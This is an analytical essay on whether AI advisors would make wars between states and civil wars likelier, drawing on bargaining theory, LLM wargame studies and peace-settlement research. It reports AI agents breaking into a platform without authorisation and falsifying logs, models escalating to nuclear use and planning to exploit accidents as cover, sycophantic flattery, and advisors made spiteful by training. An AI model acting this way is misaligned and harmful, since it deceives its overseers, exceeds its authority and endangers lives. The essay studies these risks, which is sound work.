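Better advice should make false alarms rarer. An advisor can compare a radar warning with satellite images, intercepted messages and records of the rival's past exercises within seconds. It can also prepare options long before a crisis, so the leader has already studied several responses short of an attack.

But B's advisor also lets B act faster. Suppose B used to need six hours to prepare an attack, and A's staff needed four hours to assess the warning signs. That left A's leader two hours to question the staff. If AI cuts B's preparation to 20 minutes and A's assessment to one minute, the leader has 19 minutes. The new assessment may well be better, but the leader has much less time to find out whether it is wrong.

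A government could avoid losing those 19 minutes by letting its advisor act without asking. Suppose A and B would settle on 62 to 38 if people made the decisions on both sides. A side that delegates them to its AI can move before a slower rival responds, which gets it 5 more in the settlement. If both delegate, neither has this edge. Each system that acts alone also adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a mistaken war, which would be worth 50 to A and 25 to B. Their average payoffs are:

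| | B keeps people in charge | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps people in charge | 62, 38 | 56.3, 41.2 |
| A delegates | 65.3, 32.2 | 59.6, 35.4 |

A and B each get more by delegating, whatever the other does. Two loyal advisors would therefore both recommend delegating, although both sides would do better if neither did. If both delegated, they would also face a one-in-five chance of a mistaken war.

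The temptation to delegate is weaker when mistakes do more harm. If a mistaken war were nuclear and worth −1,000 to A, its system's chance of a mistake would have to be below about 0.5 per cent for A to gain by delegating when its rival did not. Governments therefore have more reason to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons than of air defences or cyber operations, but either of those could start a nuclear crisis.

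An experimental study by Schwartz and Horowitz, cited in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), suggests that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may also be more credible because people have less control over them.

### Crises played by language models

Researchers have studied how language models behave in simulated crises, often by having the models play national leaders. An early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), used wargames among invented nations. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), most of the models in that study escalated, often suddenly and without any reliable pattern, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The models in the 2024 study are now several generations old.

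Payne ran 21 games between three more recent models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each played the leader of a nuclear power. Every turn, both sides announced what they intended to do, then secretly chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for military targets in a limited area. In 76 per cent, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. When one side took a nuclear step, which could be as mild as announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, its opponent de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time. Three games reached all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it in one. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, and a random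 accident built into the simulation turned it into all-out war.

Time pressure had a large effect on GPT-5.2. Nine of the games had no stated deadline. In the other twelve, both players knew the last possible turn, though half of these games ended well before it. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with deadlines. With deadlines, its win rate rose from zero to 75 per cent. In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 and thought GPT-5.2's restraint might be a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then made a strategic nuclear threat and won. A rival's past restraint may be a poor guide to what it will do near a deadline.

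However, the scenarios differed in more than their deadlines. In one, the players were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and whoever hesitated faced annihilation. The rules also encouraged escalation, because the side that took the more forceful action generally gained territory. The two sides could not end a game by agreeing to divide what they were fighting over, so the models had no bargaining range to find. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few to establish all of his findings with confidence.

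Jensen and colleagues, from an American policy institute and the company Scale AI, used short questions instead of long games. They gave eight models 151 scenarios, each with a fixed set of answers to choose from. They varied which country the model was advising and how they described the situation, and asked each question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model, but every model chose to use them in less than 2 per cent.

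The much higher rate in Payne's games is partly due to repetition. His games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two sides together made about 31 choices per game. If each choice carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 47 per cent of games would include it. That is only half the rate Payne found, so his scenarios, his rules and the models he tested probably account for much of the rest.

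The variation in the answers may be the most worrying result for a leader with little time. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the crisis questions. On 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. A leader with an hour to spare could ask again and notice the disagreement. But consistent advice was not necessarily safer, since Gemini gave the most consistent answers in crises and also chose nuclear use most often.

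The wording and language of a question also affected some models' choices. When Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike, three of the eight models chose nuclear options 4 to 8 percentage points more often. In Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), nine models played the last round of a game between two invented countries in different languages, with the same history each time. Some recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. Several models refused to answer when asked directly about using nuclear weapons, but took part when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game.

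It would be more useful to know whether models are more aggressive than the people they might advise. In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis, and according to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive. But this comparison doesn't show what experts would do with a model's advice. They might catch its mistakes, or defer to it because they were short of time. Jensen and colleagues didn't compare their models with experts, but they recommend that future studies do so and also test how people and models decide together. In the experiment with coloured chips described earlier, people often changed or ignored an AI's suggestions, but they were trading without time pressure and had no reason to fear an attack.

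The models in these studies also had no government to consult. Payne gave them a role, a set of stakes and a rival, but an aligned advisor would also try to find out how much risk its government would accept. The studies are therefore better evidence that models can give unstable or aggressive recommendations than of how often using one would lead a careful government into war.

### When an AI acts without orders

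During a safety exercise in 2026, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without OpenAI's authorisation. They tried to hide this by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. VOA also mentions that, according to Australia, an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal.

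Suppose agents like these belonged to a company in A and broke into B's air-defence network instead. B would find an intruder that had falsified the logs, just as it might at the start of a real attack. Suppose B had previously seen a 2 per cent chance that A was about to attack. If 90 per cent of attacks would begin with an intrusion like this, and accidents or spying cause one in 5 per cent of weeks when no attack is coming, B should now put the chance of an attack at about 27 per cent. In the earlier example, B preferred to strike once that chance was above 23 per cent. B's advisor could therefore reason correctly and still recommend going to war because of an accident.

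If such accidents became common, each one would alarm B less. If intrusions occurred in 20 per cent of quiet weeks, B's estimate of the chance of an attack would rise only to about 8 per cent, and B would wait. But A could then disguise the start of a real attack as another accident.

A can't reassure B just by calling the intrusion an accident, because an attacker would say the same. A has to do something that an attacker would avoid, such as showing B how the agents got in so that B can close the gap. A warning would also be more convincing if it came before B found the agents. But A might not know about the intrusion in time, especially if the agents had hidden their activity.

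A might also prefer to keep quiet. In Payne's games, accidents sometimes replaced a player's chosen action with a more forceful one, and only that player knew it was unintended. Players could admit the accident in their public statements, but some looked for ways to exploit it. Claude reasoned that an accidental escalation might provide cover for a deliberate one, and Gemini planned to take advantage of seeming more reckless than it was. A loyal advisor might also recommend exploiting an accident if it thought this would get its principal better terms.

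### Human control, delays and hotlines

Governments have endorsed keeping people in charge more widely than any other remedy. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have pledged in some form to keep people in control of any nuclear launch. In November 2024, the United States and China agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026).

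The understanding that Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit in November 2026 is broader because it covers all "major military actions" (quoted in AsiaOne). In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi calls more generally for AI to remain under human control at all times.

Such promises could discourage governments from delegating decisions, but they don't give leaders more time. A president with 19 minutes to decide might approve whatever the advisor recommended while officially remaining in control. The word "major" may also exclude a cyberattack on a warning system, even though such an attack could start a war.

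An agreement to wait before attacking would give leaders more time. If an advisor needs only a minute for its assessment, leaders could spend almost all of an extra two hours checking its work. But a side that broke the agreement would gain surprise, so a written promise to wait would be least reliable in the crises where leaders most needed the time.

A physical delay would be harder to break. For example, if both sides stored their nuclear warheads away from their missiles, neither could launch a nuclear attack without hours of preparation. The other side might notice and get ready, which would reduce the advantage of striking first. But this arrangement could backfire if one side began moving its warheads toward its missiles as a precaution, because the other might then race to finish first. Neither the incident channel nor the understanding on human control would impose any delay.

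A hotline can help when each side needs to know whether the other is about to attack. The United States and China first discussed an emergency channel for AI in 2023. The Los Angeles Times reports that at talks with American officials in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation treated the danger of runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. The two governments began exploring the idea of a channel again in May 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both.

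On 25 September 2026, the White House announced that the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. China's State Council confirmed this the next day in very similar words, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House did not specify who would run the channel, how it would work or which incidents it would cover, according to *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (Arab48, 2026). Before the summit, Bessent had said that the two sides had discussed the risks of uncontrolled AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups.

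Experts interviewed by VOA differed on what should count as an incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan expected the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. Triolo's lower threshold would be more useful for preventing pre-emptive war. The intruder in B's air-defence network might not count under Chan's threshold because it has done no damage, but it could still make B attack.

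Triolo also pointed out that each government would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents, or it might have nothing to pass on. He added that how long the channel lasted would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. That could make A's most convincing reassurance risky, because showing B how the agents got in might also reveal what A's systems can do.

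The channel does not yet seem to be working. On 10 November, more than six weeks after the announcement, Bessent still said only that the two sides had agreed to establish it, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). According to the Chinese account, the two sides promised more cooperation on AI at the Shenzhen summit nine days later, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough.

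Even a working communication channel would be only as fast as the people using it. Officials would have time to call each other during an attack that unfolded over several days, provided the company responsible knew what its agents were doing. But if both sides had authorised their AI systems to respond within seconds, a war could begin before officials had time to call.

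## Which causes of war would good advice leave in place?

Apart from Fearon's three causes, leaders start wars because they make mistakes or because they want something that a settlement can't give them. An aligned advisor should try to correct its principal's mistakes, and more time to think would help a leader who has misjudged a crisis. But more time would not stop a leader who understands the odds and wants to fight anyway. The advisor will serve its principal's aims even when they lead to war, including the wars that the Center on Long-Term Risk set aside because a principal would endorse them.

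### Mistakes an advisor could correct

In *Why Nations Still Fight*, Lebow (2025) examined 88 uses of force between states since 1945 and found miscalculation in nearly three-quarters of them. Leaders misjudged their opponents' strength, resolve or intentions, and sometimes their own country's. Many planned only for the opening stage and had no alternative if it failed. Lebow thinks the information they needed was often available and they ignored it. In an earlier study of wars since 1648, he found that states that started wars won only about half of them and achieved their political goals in about a quarter.

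These figures don't show how many wars better advice would prevent. A state can rationally start a war it will probably lose, as A did when its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. Misjudgements are also easier to recognise once everyone knows how a war ended. And because the data include only cases where states used force, they can't show whether leaders make fewer mistakes in crises that end peacefully. An honest advisor would also correct mistakes that prevent wars. Lebow accepts that some do, for instance when a leader overestimates an enemy.

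Overconfidence often persists because leaders need to believe they will succeed. Lebow's 2010 article *The Past and Future of War* calls this motivated bias. A leader who thinks only war can solve his problems becomes anxious about the danger and reduces the anxiety by denying the danger. He asks subordinates and intelligence agencies for encouraging reports and stops listening to warnings. Lebow and his colleagues found this pattern in Germany, Austria and Russia in 1914, and in Argentina before it invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982. An advisor could make denial harder by listing everything that has to go right for a plan to work, but the leader could still ignore the list.

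Leaders also misread what other states intend. Lebow counts nine wars since 1648 that drew in most of the great powers. In six of them, the states that started the fighting expected a short war against an isolated, weaker enemy. Austria wanted to fight only Serbia in 1914, but Russia, France and Britain joined in. An advisor could estimate how likely each outside power is to intervene.

Good advice could also help prevent the spirals of suspicion that the political scientist Robert Jervis studied, in which each side mistakes the other's precautions for preparations to attack. Suppose A thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that B is planning an attack, and B then holds a large military exercise. If an aggressive B would hold the exercise 90 per cent of the time and a frightened B 80 per cent of the time, A should raise its estimate only to about 11 per cent, but a nervous government could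 easily raise it much further.

Officials sometimes hide the danger of war from their own leaders. In 1950, China tried to deter American forces from invading North Korea, but according to Lebow, General Douglas MacArthur deliberately misled Washington about the risk of war. An advisor with direct access to the intelligence might have exposed the deception. However, Lebow adds that the Truman administration also felt compelled to invade for domestic political reasons, which better intelligence would not have removed.

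Groupthink is the tendency of close groups to suppress doubts to preserve agreement. An AI has no career to protect, so it can raise objections that a minister would keep to himself. But it could also make the group's views too similar. If five ministers each have an independent 20 per cent chance of misjudging a plan, a majority will be wrong only about 6 per cent of the time. If all five repeat the answer of a single AI that is also wrong 20 per cent of the time, the majority will be wrong as often as the AI is.

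Lebow doubts that better procedures are the main remedy. He puts more weight on the assumptions that leaders bring to a decision and rarely state, such as the belief that force will achieve their goals at low cost. An AI advisor could ask a leader to state and defend these assumptions, but one trained mainly on its own government's documents might share them.

### Would the advisor flatter its leader?

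Correcting a leader means disagreeing with him, but current AI models tend to agree with their users and praise them too much, which researchers call sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 50 per cent more than people did.

In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with an AI. On average, people who talked to a flattering version rated themselves 25 per cent more in the right than people who talked to an unflattering one, and were 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise try to repair the relationship. Even so, they trusted the flattering AI more and thought its answers were better. Its answers were less likely to mention the other person or that person's point of view. A leader who described a border dispute to such an advisor might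 hear a lot about his own country's grievances and very little about the rival's.

A small amount of flattery on both sides could start a war. Suppose each advisor in the running example persuades its own government that its chance of victory is 0.13 higher than it is. A then puts its chance of winning at 0.73 instead of 0.6, while B puts A's chance at 0.47. A won't accept less than 63 and B won't grant more than 62, so they fight.

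A flattering AI doesn't always make decisions worse. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with an AI, which offered 63 per cent more arguments for their leaning than against it. Yet compared with people who had no AI, they moved away from their initial leanings, probably because the AI also gave them useful information. This effect was weaker when the AI was instructed to flatter more, but even then choices were no more extreme than without AI. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82 per cent had predicted that the ordinary AI would push people further in the direction they were leaning.

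The two findings are compatible. Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering AI with an unflattering one, so their experiments don't show whether people would have done better with no AI. The subject may also matter. A leader's dispute with a hated rival is probably more like a personal quarrel than an investment decision, so the results on quarrels may be the better guide to how flattery would affect him.

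Flattery may also prevent people from testing their beliefs. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which 557 people tried to discover a hidden rule, and compares AI feedback that confirmed their guesses with feedback that challenged them. Conlon and Schwardmann cite the paper as evidence that AI can strengthen confirmation bias, the habit of interpreting new information in favour of existing beliefs.

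Leaders can also choose which advisor to use. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman said there was little demand for a service that openly promised to lie to its customers. Even the Soviet Communist Party named its newspaper *Pravda* ("truth"). But people like media that confirm their beliefs, and Shulman thought they might accept a biased AI if it came with an excuse, such as the claim that their religion can't be wrong. A government could similarly instruct its advisor to treat its territorial claims as unquestionably just. That might also make the advisor less honest about how willing the enemy is to fight for the same territory.

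A government that wants the truth can test for flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann sent 54 other models the same questions from imaginary users with opposite leanings, and measured how far the answers favoured each user's view. A's staff could run a similar test by telling one copy of its advisor that the leader favours an attack and another that he opposes it. If the two copies give different odds of victory, at least one is telling the leader what he wants to hear.

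### When the leader gains and the country pays

Accurate advice won't prevent a war that serves the leader's own interests. Suppose A's leader bears only 2 of the 10 in costs, while soldiers and taxpayers bear the rest, and he values victory itself at 30 for the fame and power it would bring him. War is then worth 0.6 × 130 − 2 = 76 to him. B will concede at most 75, so they fight. Neither side has kept a secret or made an error, and an advisor loyal to A's leader would confirm his calculation.

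Rationalists reply that such motives usually change the terms of a deal without preventing one. If A's leader escaped most of the costs of war but gained nothing personally from victory, he would settle for 58 instead of 50. If he bore all the costs but valued victory at 30, he would settle for 68. B would accept either deal. War becomes unavoidable only when his private motives add more than 25 to his demand, because the two sides save only 25 by keeping the peace. Here they add 26, but B might still win him over with a small personal favour, such as a prize or a guarantee of safety, that was worth more than 1 to him and cost B very little.

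Jackson and Morelli (2007), in *Political Bias and War*, measure this problem by a leader's political bias, which is the leader's share of the gains from war divided by his share of what the country puts at risk. A leader with a bias of 1 weighs gains and losses the way the whole country does. If both countries have such leaders and can make binding deals, some payment will always prevent a war between them.

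Take two equally rich countries with equal chances of winning. War costs each 5 per cent of its wealth, and the winner takes 20 per cent of the loser's. If one leader is unbiased, Jackson and Morelli's model predicts the following:

| The other leader's bias | Result |
|---|---|
| Below 1.5 | He prefers peace even without a payment |
| Between 1.5 and 3 | He would attack, but a payment stops him |
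| Above 3 | He demands more than the unbiased leader will pay, and they fight |

If both leaders have a bias of 2, each wants war and no payment can prevent it, although either would make a deal with an unbiased leader. Jackson and Morelli suggest this may help explain why democracies rarely fight each other, if elections and other checks make their leaders less biased.

A leader may also start a war to stay in power. If he expects to be removed anyway, losing the war would leave him little worse off, and winning might save him. Political scientists call this gambling for resurrection. The temptation should be strongest for a leader who expects prison or death after losing office. Because a loyal advisor serves the leader's interests, it might help him choose the war most likely to save him, just as it might recommend a treaty that protects him from being overthrown.

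The evidence on how often this happens is mixed. Zeigler, Pierskalla and Mazumder (2013), in *War and the Reelection Motive*, studied 48 democracies with term limits and found that leaders in their final term were more likely to start conflicts than leaders who could still run for re-election. This suggests that in democracies, fear of the voters restrains leaders more often than it leads them to fight. We can infer little from this about dictators, who may face much worse than retirement if they lose power.

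Individual leaders clearly matter, but it is hard to say how much. Lebow suggests that nearly 10 per cent of the uses of force he studied might not have happened if Idi Amin, Muammar Gaddafi, Saddam Hussein and Vladimir Putin had never come to power. He adds that different leaders elsewhere might then have started other wars.

### Status, honour and revenge

The economist Christopher Blattman uses the term "intangible incentives" for rewards of war such as glory and vengeance. In his 2010 article, Lebow tried to count how often such motives lead to war. He listed interstate wars since 1648 that caused at least 1,000 combat deaths and involved at least one great or rising power. He then used historians' accounts, and sometimes original documents, to judge why states started these wars. He found 107 motives for 94 wars, because some states had more than one.

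| Motive | Number | Share of motives | What Lebow included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 62 | 58% | A state's rank among other states |
| Security | 19 | 18% | Protecting territory, independence or the regime |
| Revenge | 11 | 10% | Mostly attempts to regain territory lost in an earlier war |
| Interest | 8 | 7% | Increasing wealth |
| Other | 7 | 7% | Mixed cases, including some wars begun for domestic politics and Hitler's wars of aggression |

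These numbers depend heavily on Lebow's judgement, and he was testing his own theory that standing is the main cause of war. He says he favoured other motives wherever he could. For example, he thinks standing mattered more than security to Germany and Austria in 1914, but he counted both. The table also covers only the states that started wars, and the states they attacked were often fighting for their security.

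Someone who accepts the bargaining theory could agree with all these figures and still ask why the two sides didn't make a deal. The answer depends on whether a leader values having the territory or winning it in a war. Suppose A's leader still bears only 2 of the costs, but would take the same extra pride in territory that B handed over peacefully. A share x would then be worth 1.3x to him, so he would settle for about 58.5. The bargaining range disappears only if the extra 30 comes from victory in war.

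According to Lebow, states have historically gained standing mainly by fighting. The great powers excluded Japan in the nineteenth century, then quickly accepted it after it defeated Russia in 1905. Honour can even make a hopeless battle attractive. In November 1918, Admiral Tirpitz and General Ludendorff opposed an armistice and wanted a last battle on German soil to uphold the country's honour. They did not expect to win, so a better forecast would not have changed their minds.

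An advisor could look for peaceful ways to give a leader the recognition he wants. If a public ceremony were worth 10 to A's leader, he would settle for 66 instead of 76, and B would accept. But status is relative, so the ceremony might humiliate B. If that were as bad for B's leaders as losing 10, they would grant only 65, and there would still be no deal.

An honest advisor could also correct a leader who wrongly expects a war to bring him status. Lebow argues that war has mostly stopped being an effective way to gain standing, and notes that America's standing fell steeply in opinion polls after it invaded Iraq in 2003. In his more recent book, he says that the great powers have been among the last to learn this. But correcting a leader's expectations about status would not remove his motive for war if he wants victory for its own sake.

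Ideology can leave even less to negotiate. If A's leaders believe that B's system of government must not exist, a border settlement gives them little of what they want. Shulman worried that AI could make such beliefs more extreme. If Iran's ruling clerics saw that some AI systems weakened people's faith and others strengthened it, they might favor the ones that strengthened it for everyone, including themselves. Officials competing to prove their loyalty could then push the regime further in the same direction.

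### Spite

A side is spiteful if it values the other side's losses for their own sake. In the running example, B would lose 60 of the prize on average in a war and suffer another 15 in damage, for a total of 75. Suppose A values each unit that B loses at half a unit of its own. War is now worth 50 + 37.5 = 87.5 to A. A settlement that gives A a share x is worth 1.5x to A, because B gives up x. A will therefore accept no less than about 58.3, and the range of settlements both sides would accept shrinks from 25 to about 17.

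If A cares as much about B's losses as about its own gains, it won't accept less than 62.5. If B feels the same way about A, B won't grant more than 62.5, so only one deal remains. If either side hates the other more than that, no deal remains.

A's spite alone can't eliminate the bargaining range in this example, because B's concessions also satisfy it. But a leader who wants revenge may take pleasure in the damage war does to B and none in B's concessions. If A values each unit of war damage to B at 2, war is worth 50 + 30 = 80 to A, which is more than B will concede.

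Clifton groups spite with other "conflict-prone preferences", such as a liking for risk and unforgivingness. An unforgiving side would rather punish its rival indefinitely than accept anything except its preferred settlement. He thinks neither side is likely to prefer war to every possible deal. But weaker forms of these preferences make the other causes of war more dangerous, because they narrow the range of deals both sides would accept, so a smaller secret or error can prevent agreement.

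An AI advisor could also become spiteful even if its principal is not. Clifton warns that this could happen if developers select the systems that do best relative to their opponents. A 60 to 40 settlement puts A 20 ahead of B, while a war worth 50 to A and 25 to B puts A 25 ahead. Training on relative scores would therefore reward an advisor for choosing war, even though A would get 10 less than from the settlement.

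### Whom does the advisor serve?

The earlier examples treated A's government and A's people as a single principal. When their interests differ, their advisors recommend different things. Suppose war is worth 76 to A's leader but only 50 to the country. The leader's advisor recommends war, while an advisor loyal to the country recommends accepting any share above 50.

The leader already knows that the war would be bad for the country, so repeating it won't change his mind. An advisor loyal to the country would have to influence him another way, such as by refusing to plan the attack or by giving parliament the same advice. Shulman suggested that public advice could put pressure on leaders, because voters would judge a politician more harshly if he ignored an honest AI and things went wrong. If this pressure reduced the value of war to A's leader by another 2, to 74, B could satisfy him. But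 B would also learn from the published advice that A should settle for as little as 50.

An AI advisor's loyalty to the leader does less harm when he benefits from serving the country. Shulman argued, for example, that if President Trump had asked an AI how to improve his chances of re-election in 2020, it would have advised him to get Covid-19 vaccines out sooner, which would also have been good for the public. Likewise, if starting a war would lose a leader the next election, an AI that aims only to advance his career should advise him against it.

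An advisor loyal to the country might even recommend choosing a biased leader. Suppose the two sides always settle in the middle of the bargaining range. A gets 62.5 with an unbiased leader. If its leader bears only 2 of the costs and gains nothing from victory itself, the range starts at 58 and A gets 66.5. Jackson and Morelli show that when payments can prevent war, at least one country will choose a biased leader to get better terms. *Bargaining with a biased autocrat* extends their model to long-serving leaders and finds that a country that can choose its leader will always choose one biased towards war.

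A could do the same with its AI negotiator by telling it to ignore most of the costs of war, but B could copy this. If B's negotiator counted only 3 of B's 15 in costs, it would grant A at most 63. The two sides would then settle at 60.5 for A and 39.5 for B, close to the original terms, but the range of deals both would accept would be only 5 wide instead of 25. In trying to gain an advantage, the two countries would have made it much easier to start a war by mistake.

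An advisor that serves the country may also still favor war. Lebow argues that people who identify with a nation gain self-esteem from its victories and feel humiliated by its defeats. If A's citizens bore the full cost of 10 and valued victory at 30, war would be worth 68 to them, and B could still offer enough to prevent it. If they valued victory at 45, war would be worth 77. B could no longer offer enough, and an advisor that faithfully served A's citizens would recommend fighting.

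## Would AI advisors help to end civil wars?

A civil war usually has to end with a single army. The rebels give up their weapons and then depend on the government they were fighting to keep a promise that no court or neutral police force can yet enforce. When two states make peace, each keeps its army, so if one cheats, the other can resume fighting from roughly where it stopped.

In *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (1997), Barbara Walter argues that this is why so few civil wars end in a deal. Of the 41 civil wars she studied, fought between 1940 and 1990, only 20 per cent ended in a negotiated settlement, compared with 55 per cent of wars between states. The two sides could often agree on terms. Seventeen of the civil wars had formal peace talks, which produced at least a draft ceasefire in all but one. In many cases, negotiators settled the political and economic questions,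 then got stuck on who would protect the fighters once they had disarmed.

A better negotiator would not remove that obstacle. Walter found that wars over easily divided stakes were no more likely to end in a deal than other wars, and that only half of the eight successful settlements involved a mediator.

### Does an outside guarantee work?

In six of the wars Walter studied, an outside power promised to protect both sides during the transition. Some guarantors only made a public pledge, while others sent more than 10,000 soldiers. All six wars ended in a settlement, but only two of the other 35 did. Most of those 35 never reached formal talks, so it is fairer to compare the six with the 11 wars that had talks but no guarantee, two of which ended in a settlement. If guarantees made no difference, the chance that all six guaranteed wars would be among the eight that ended in a settlement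 would be about one in 440.

The two exceptions were Colombia in 1958 and Yemen in 1970. According to Walter, neither side in these wars had an organised army of its own to disband, so neither had to go through a period of helplessness.

Outside powers may offer guarantees mainly where they already expect peace. Walter's best evidence against this comes from deals that collapsed when the guarantor failed to appear. In Uganda in 1985, the two sides agreed on a new national army and a shared military council. Britain and Canada then declined to join the peacekeeping force, and nobody carried out the terms. But Britain and Canada may have stayed away because they expected the deal to fail. Walter also counted a very large foreign force as a guarantee if it brought peace, so her guarantees succeed partly by definition. Both of her strongest guarantees, in Lebanon in 1958 and 1976, were forces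 of this kind.

Later research still finds that outside forces help. In an interview with Legatis (2011), published in *Q&A*, the political scientist Page Fortna says that peacekeeping halves the risk of a return to war. *The Extraordinary Relationship between Peacekeeping and Peace* (2020), a review of many peacekeeping studies, says the more pressing questions are now how, when and why peacekeeping works. The answers matter for AI because it might take over peacekeepers' monitoring and reporting long before it could take over the fighting.

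Other researchers question whether a settlement should always be the aim. Toft, in *Ending Civil Wars*, criticises both scholars who assume that ending violence early is always best and those who would let the two sides fight until one wins. IDOS (2015), a German research institute, reports that wars ended by agreement lasted eight times as long on average as wars ended by victory, and that the most common outcome was a continuing contest with limited force.

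### Why some civil wars last for decades

In *Why Do Some Civil Wars Last So Much Longer than Others?*, Fearon (2004) studied 128 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999. He estimated that half of all civil wars last longer than about seven years, but the figure varied greatly by type:

| Type of civil war | Number of wars | Estimated median length in years |
|---|---|---|
| Began with a coup or popular revolution | 22 | 2.1 |
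| Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union | 13 | 2.3 |
| Against a colonial power | 13 | 4.7 |
| "Sons of the soil": a minority on a country's edge fights over settlers or local resources | 21 | 23.2 |
| Rebels paid for by contraband such as diamonds or cocaine | 17 | 28.1 |

Some wars belong to more than one type. Fearon found the types by searching the same data he used to check them, and he admits he should have set some cases aside to test them on.

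His model shows how such wars can continue when neither side has secrets. Rebels in a distant region can start a war only when the government is weak, perhaps after an economic crash. The government would promise them self-rule to prevent the war, but both sides know that it will take back the concession once it recovers.

Suppose the region yields 100 a year and the government is weak one year in five. During a war, neither side gets this income. Each also loses 10 a year and has a 5 per cent chance of winning in any year. If the rebels lose, they can rise again the next time the government is weak. If both sides value next year's income at 90 per cent of this year's, a permanent even split would be worth 500 to each, while war is worth about 217 to the rebels and 38 to the government. They still fight, for ten years on average, because the government can't commit to the split.

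A guarantor could solve this problem even if it were unreliable, provided the rebels kept their weapons. If its failure meant only that the government took back the whole region, the rebels would accept up to a 40 per cent chance of failure each year. But if they had disarmed and failure meant that the government could kill them, an outcome they value at −1,000, the chance would have to be below 3 per cent a year. Walter similarly says that a disarmament plan that is 95 per cent safe may still be too dangerous for the people who have to follow it.

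Fearon asks why rebels must disarm at all, when they could keep their guns and agree not to use them. If they did, a much weaker guarantor would be enough, but the government would have to live with an army it didn't control.

Sharing power in the capital is harder still. In *Civil war termination*, Fearon and Laitin (2008) argue that neither side can credibly promise not to seize full control, a side that seizes it can't promise to spare the loser, and a loser who is spared can't promise not to go back to war. Killing a rival is therefore, in their words, "a matter of prudence rather than passion". Among the 119 finished conflicts they examined, power-sharing was rare in wars over the central government.

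In their model, an attempt to share power breaks down at once, and the winner takes everything. Both sides still prefer this gamble to war if 2c ≥ pd + k(1 − pδ). Here c is what a year of fighting costs each side, p is the chance that a year of fighting ends in stalemate, d is what a defeated side suffers each year, k is what it costs the winner to eliminate the loser, and δ is how much next year's income counts compared with this year's. Suppose c and k are 10, and p and δ are 0.9. If d is 10, the right-hand side is 10.9, which is less than 20, so both sides take the gamble. If d is 60, the right-hand side is 55.9, so they keep fighting. An outsider might therefore be able to get the two sides to risk an election by protecting the loser's life, even if it could not protect the loser's share of power.

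Better forecasts would help less during a civil war than before one. *On the Duration of Civil War* reports evidence consistent with the idea that some rebellions are mistakes, in which military optimism keeps the two sides from seeing a deal that would benefit both. Fearon accepts that private information may matter early on, but he doubts that two sides still have important secrets after many years of fighting. If he is right, an accurate advisor would do the most good in the first year or two. It might also give a rebel leader who controls a diamond mine a reason to keep fighting, by showing him that he earns more from the war than he would from peace.

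### From ceasefire to first election

Walter's guarantors were governments with soldiers, so we can only infer what an AI guarantor would achieve from what those governments did. The experiments with AI mediators described earlier are also weak evidence here, because none involved armed factions.

In Nigeria's civil war, Ibo leaders refused a ceasefire because they feared a massacre, and the government refused because it expected the rebels to rearm. An AI monitor that compared satellite images with flight records might have reassured the government that arms shipments would be reported. It would have reassured the Ibos less, because it could have recorded a massacre but not stopped one. Each side's advisor could propose a ceasefire line that left neither side exposed, but a loyal advisor might also explain how to rearm undetected.

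**Disarmament.** Zimbabwe's 1979 settlement placed many of the rebels' assembly points near the borders with Mozambique and Zambia, so that disarmed fighters could escape an attack. The rebels still signed only after Britain agreed to send 1,200 Commonwealth soldiers, some of whom would stay at the assembly points. Advisors could choose such sites well and plan for both sides to give up weapons in small, matching steps. But Walter points out that however gradual the plan, each side eventually becomes unable to defend itself.

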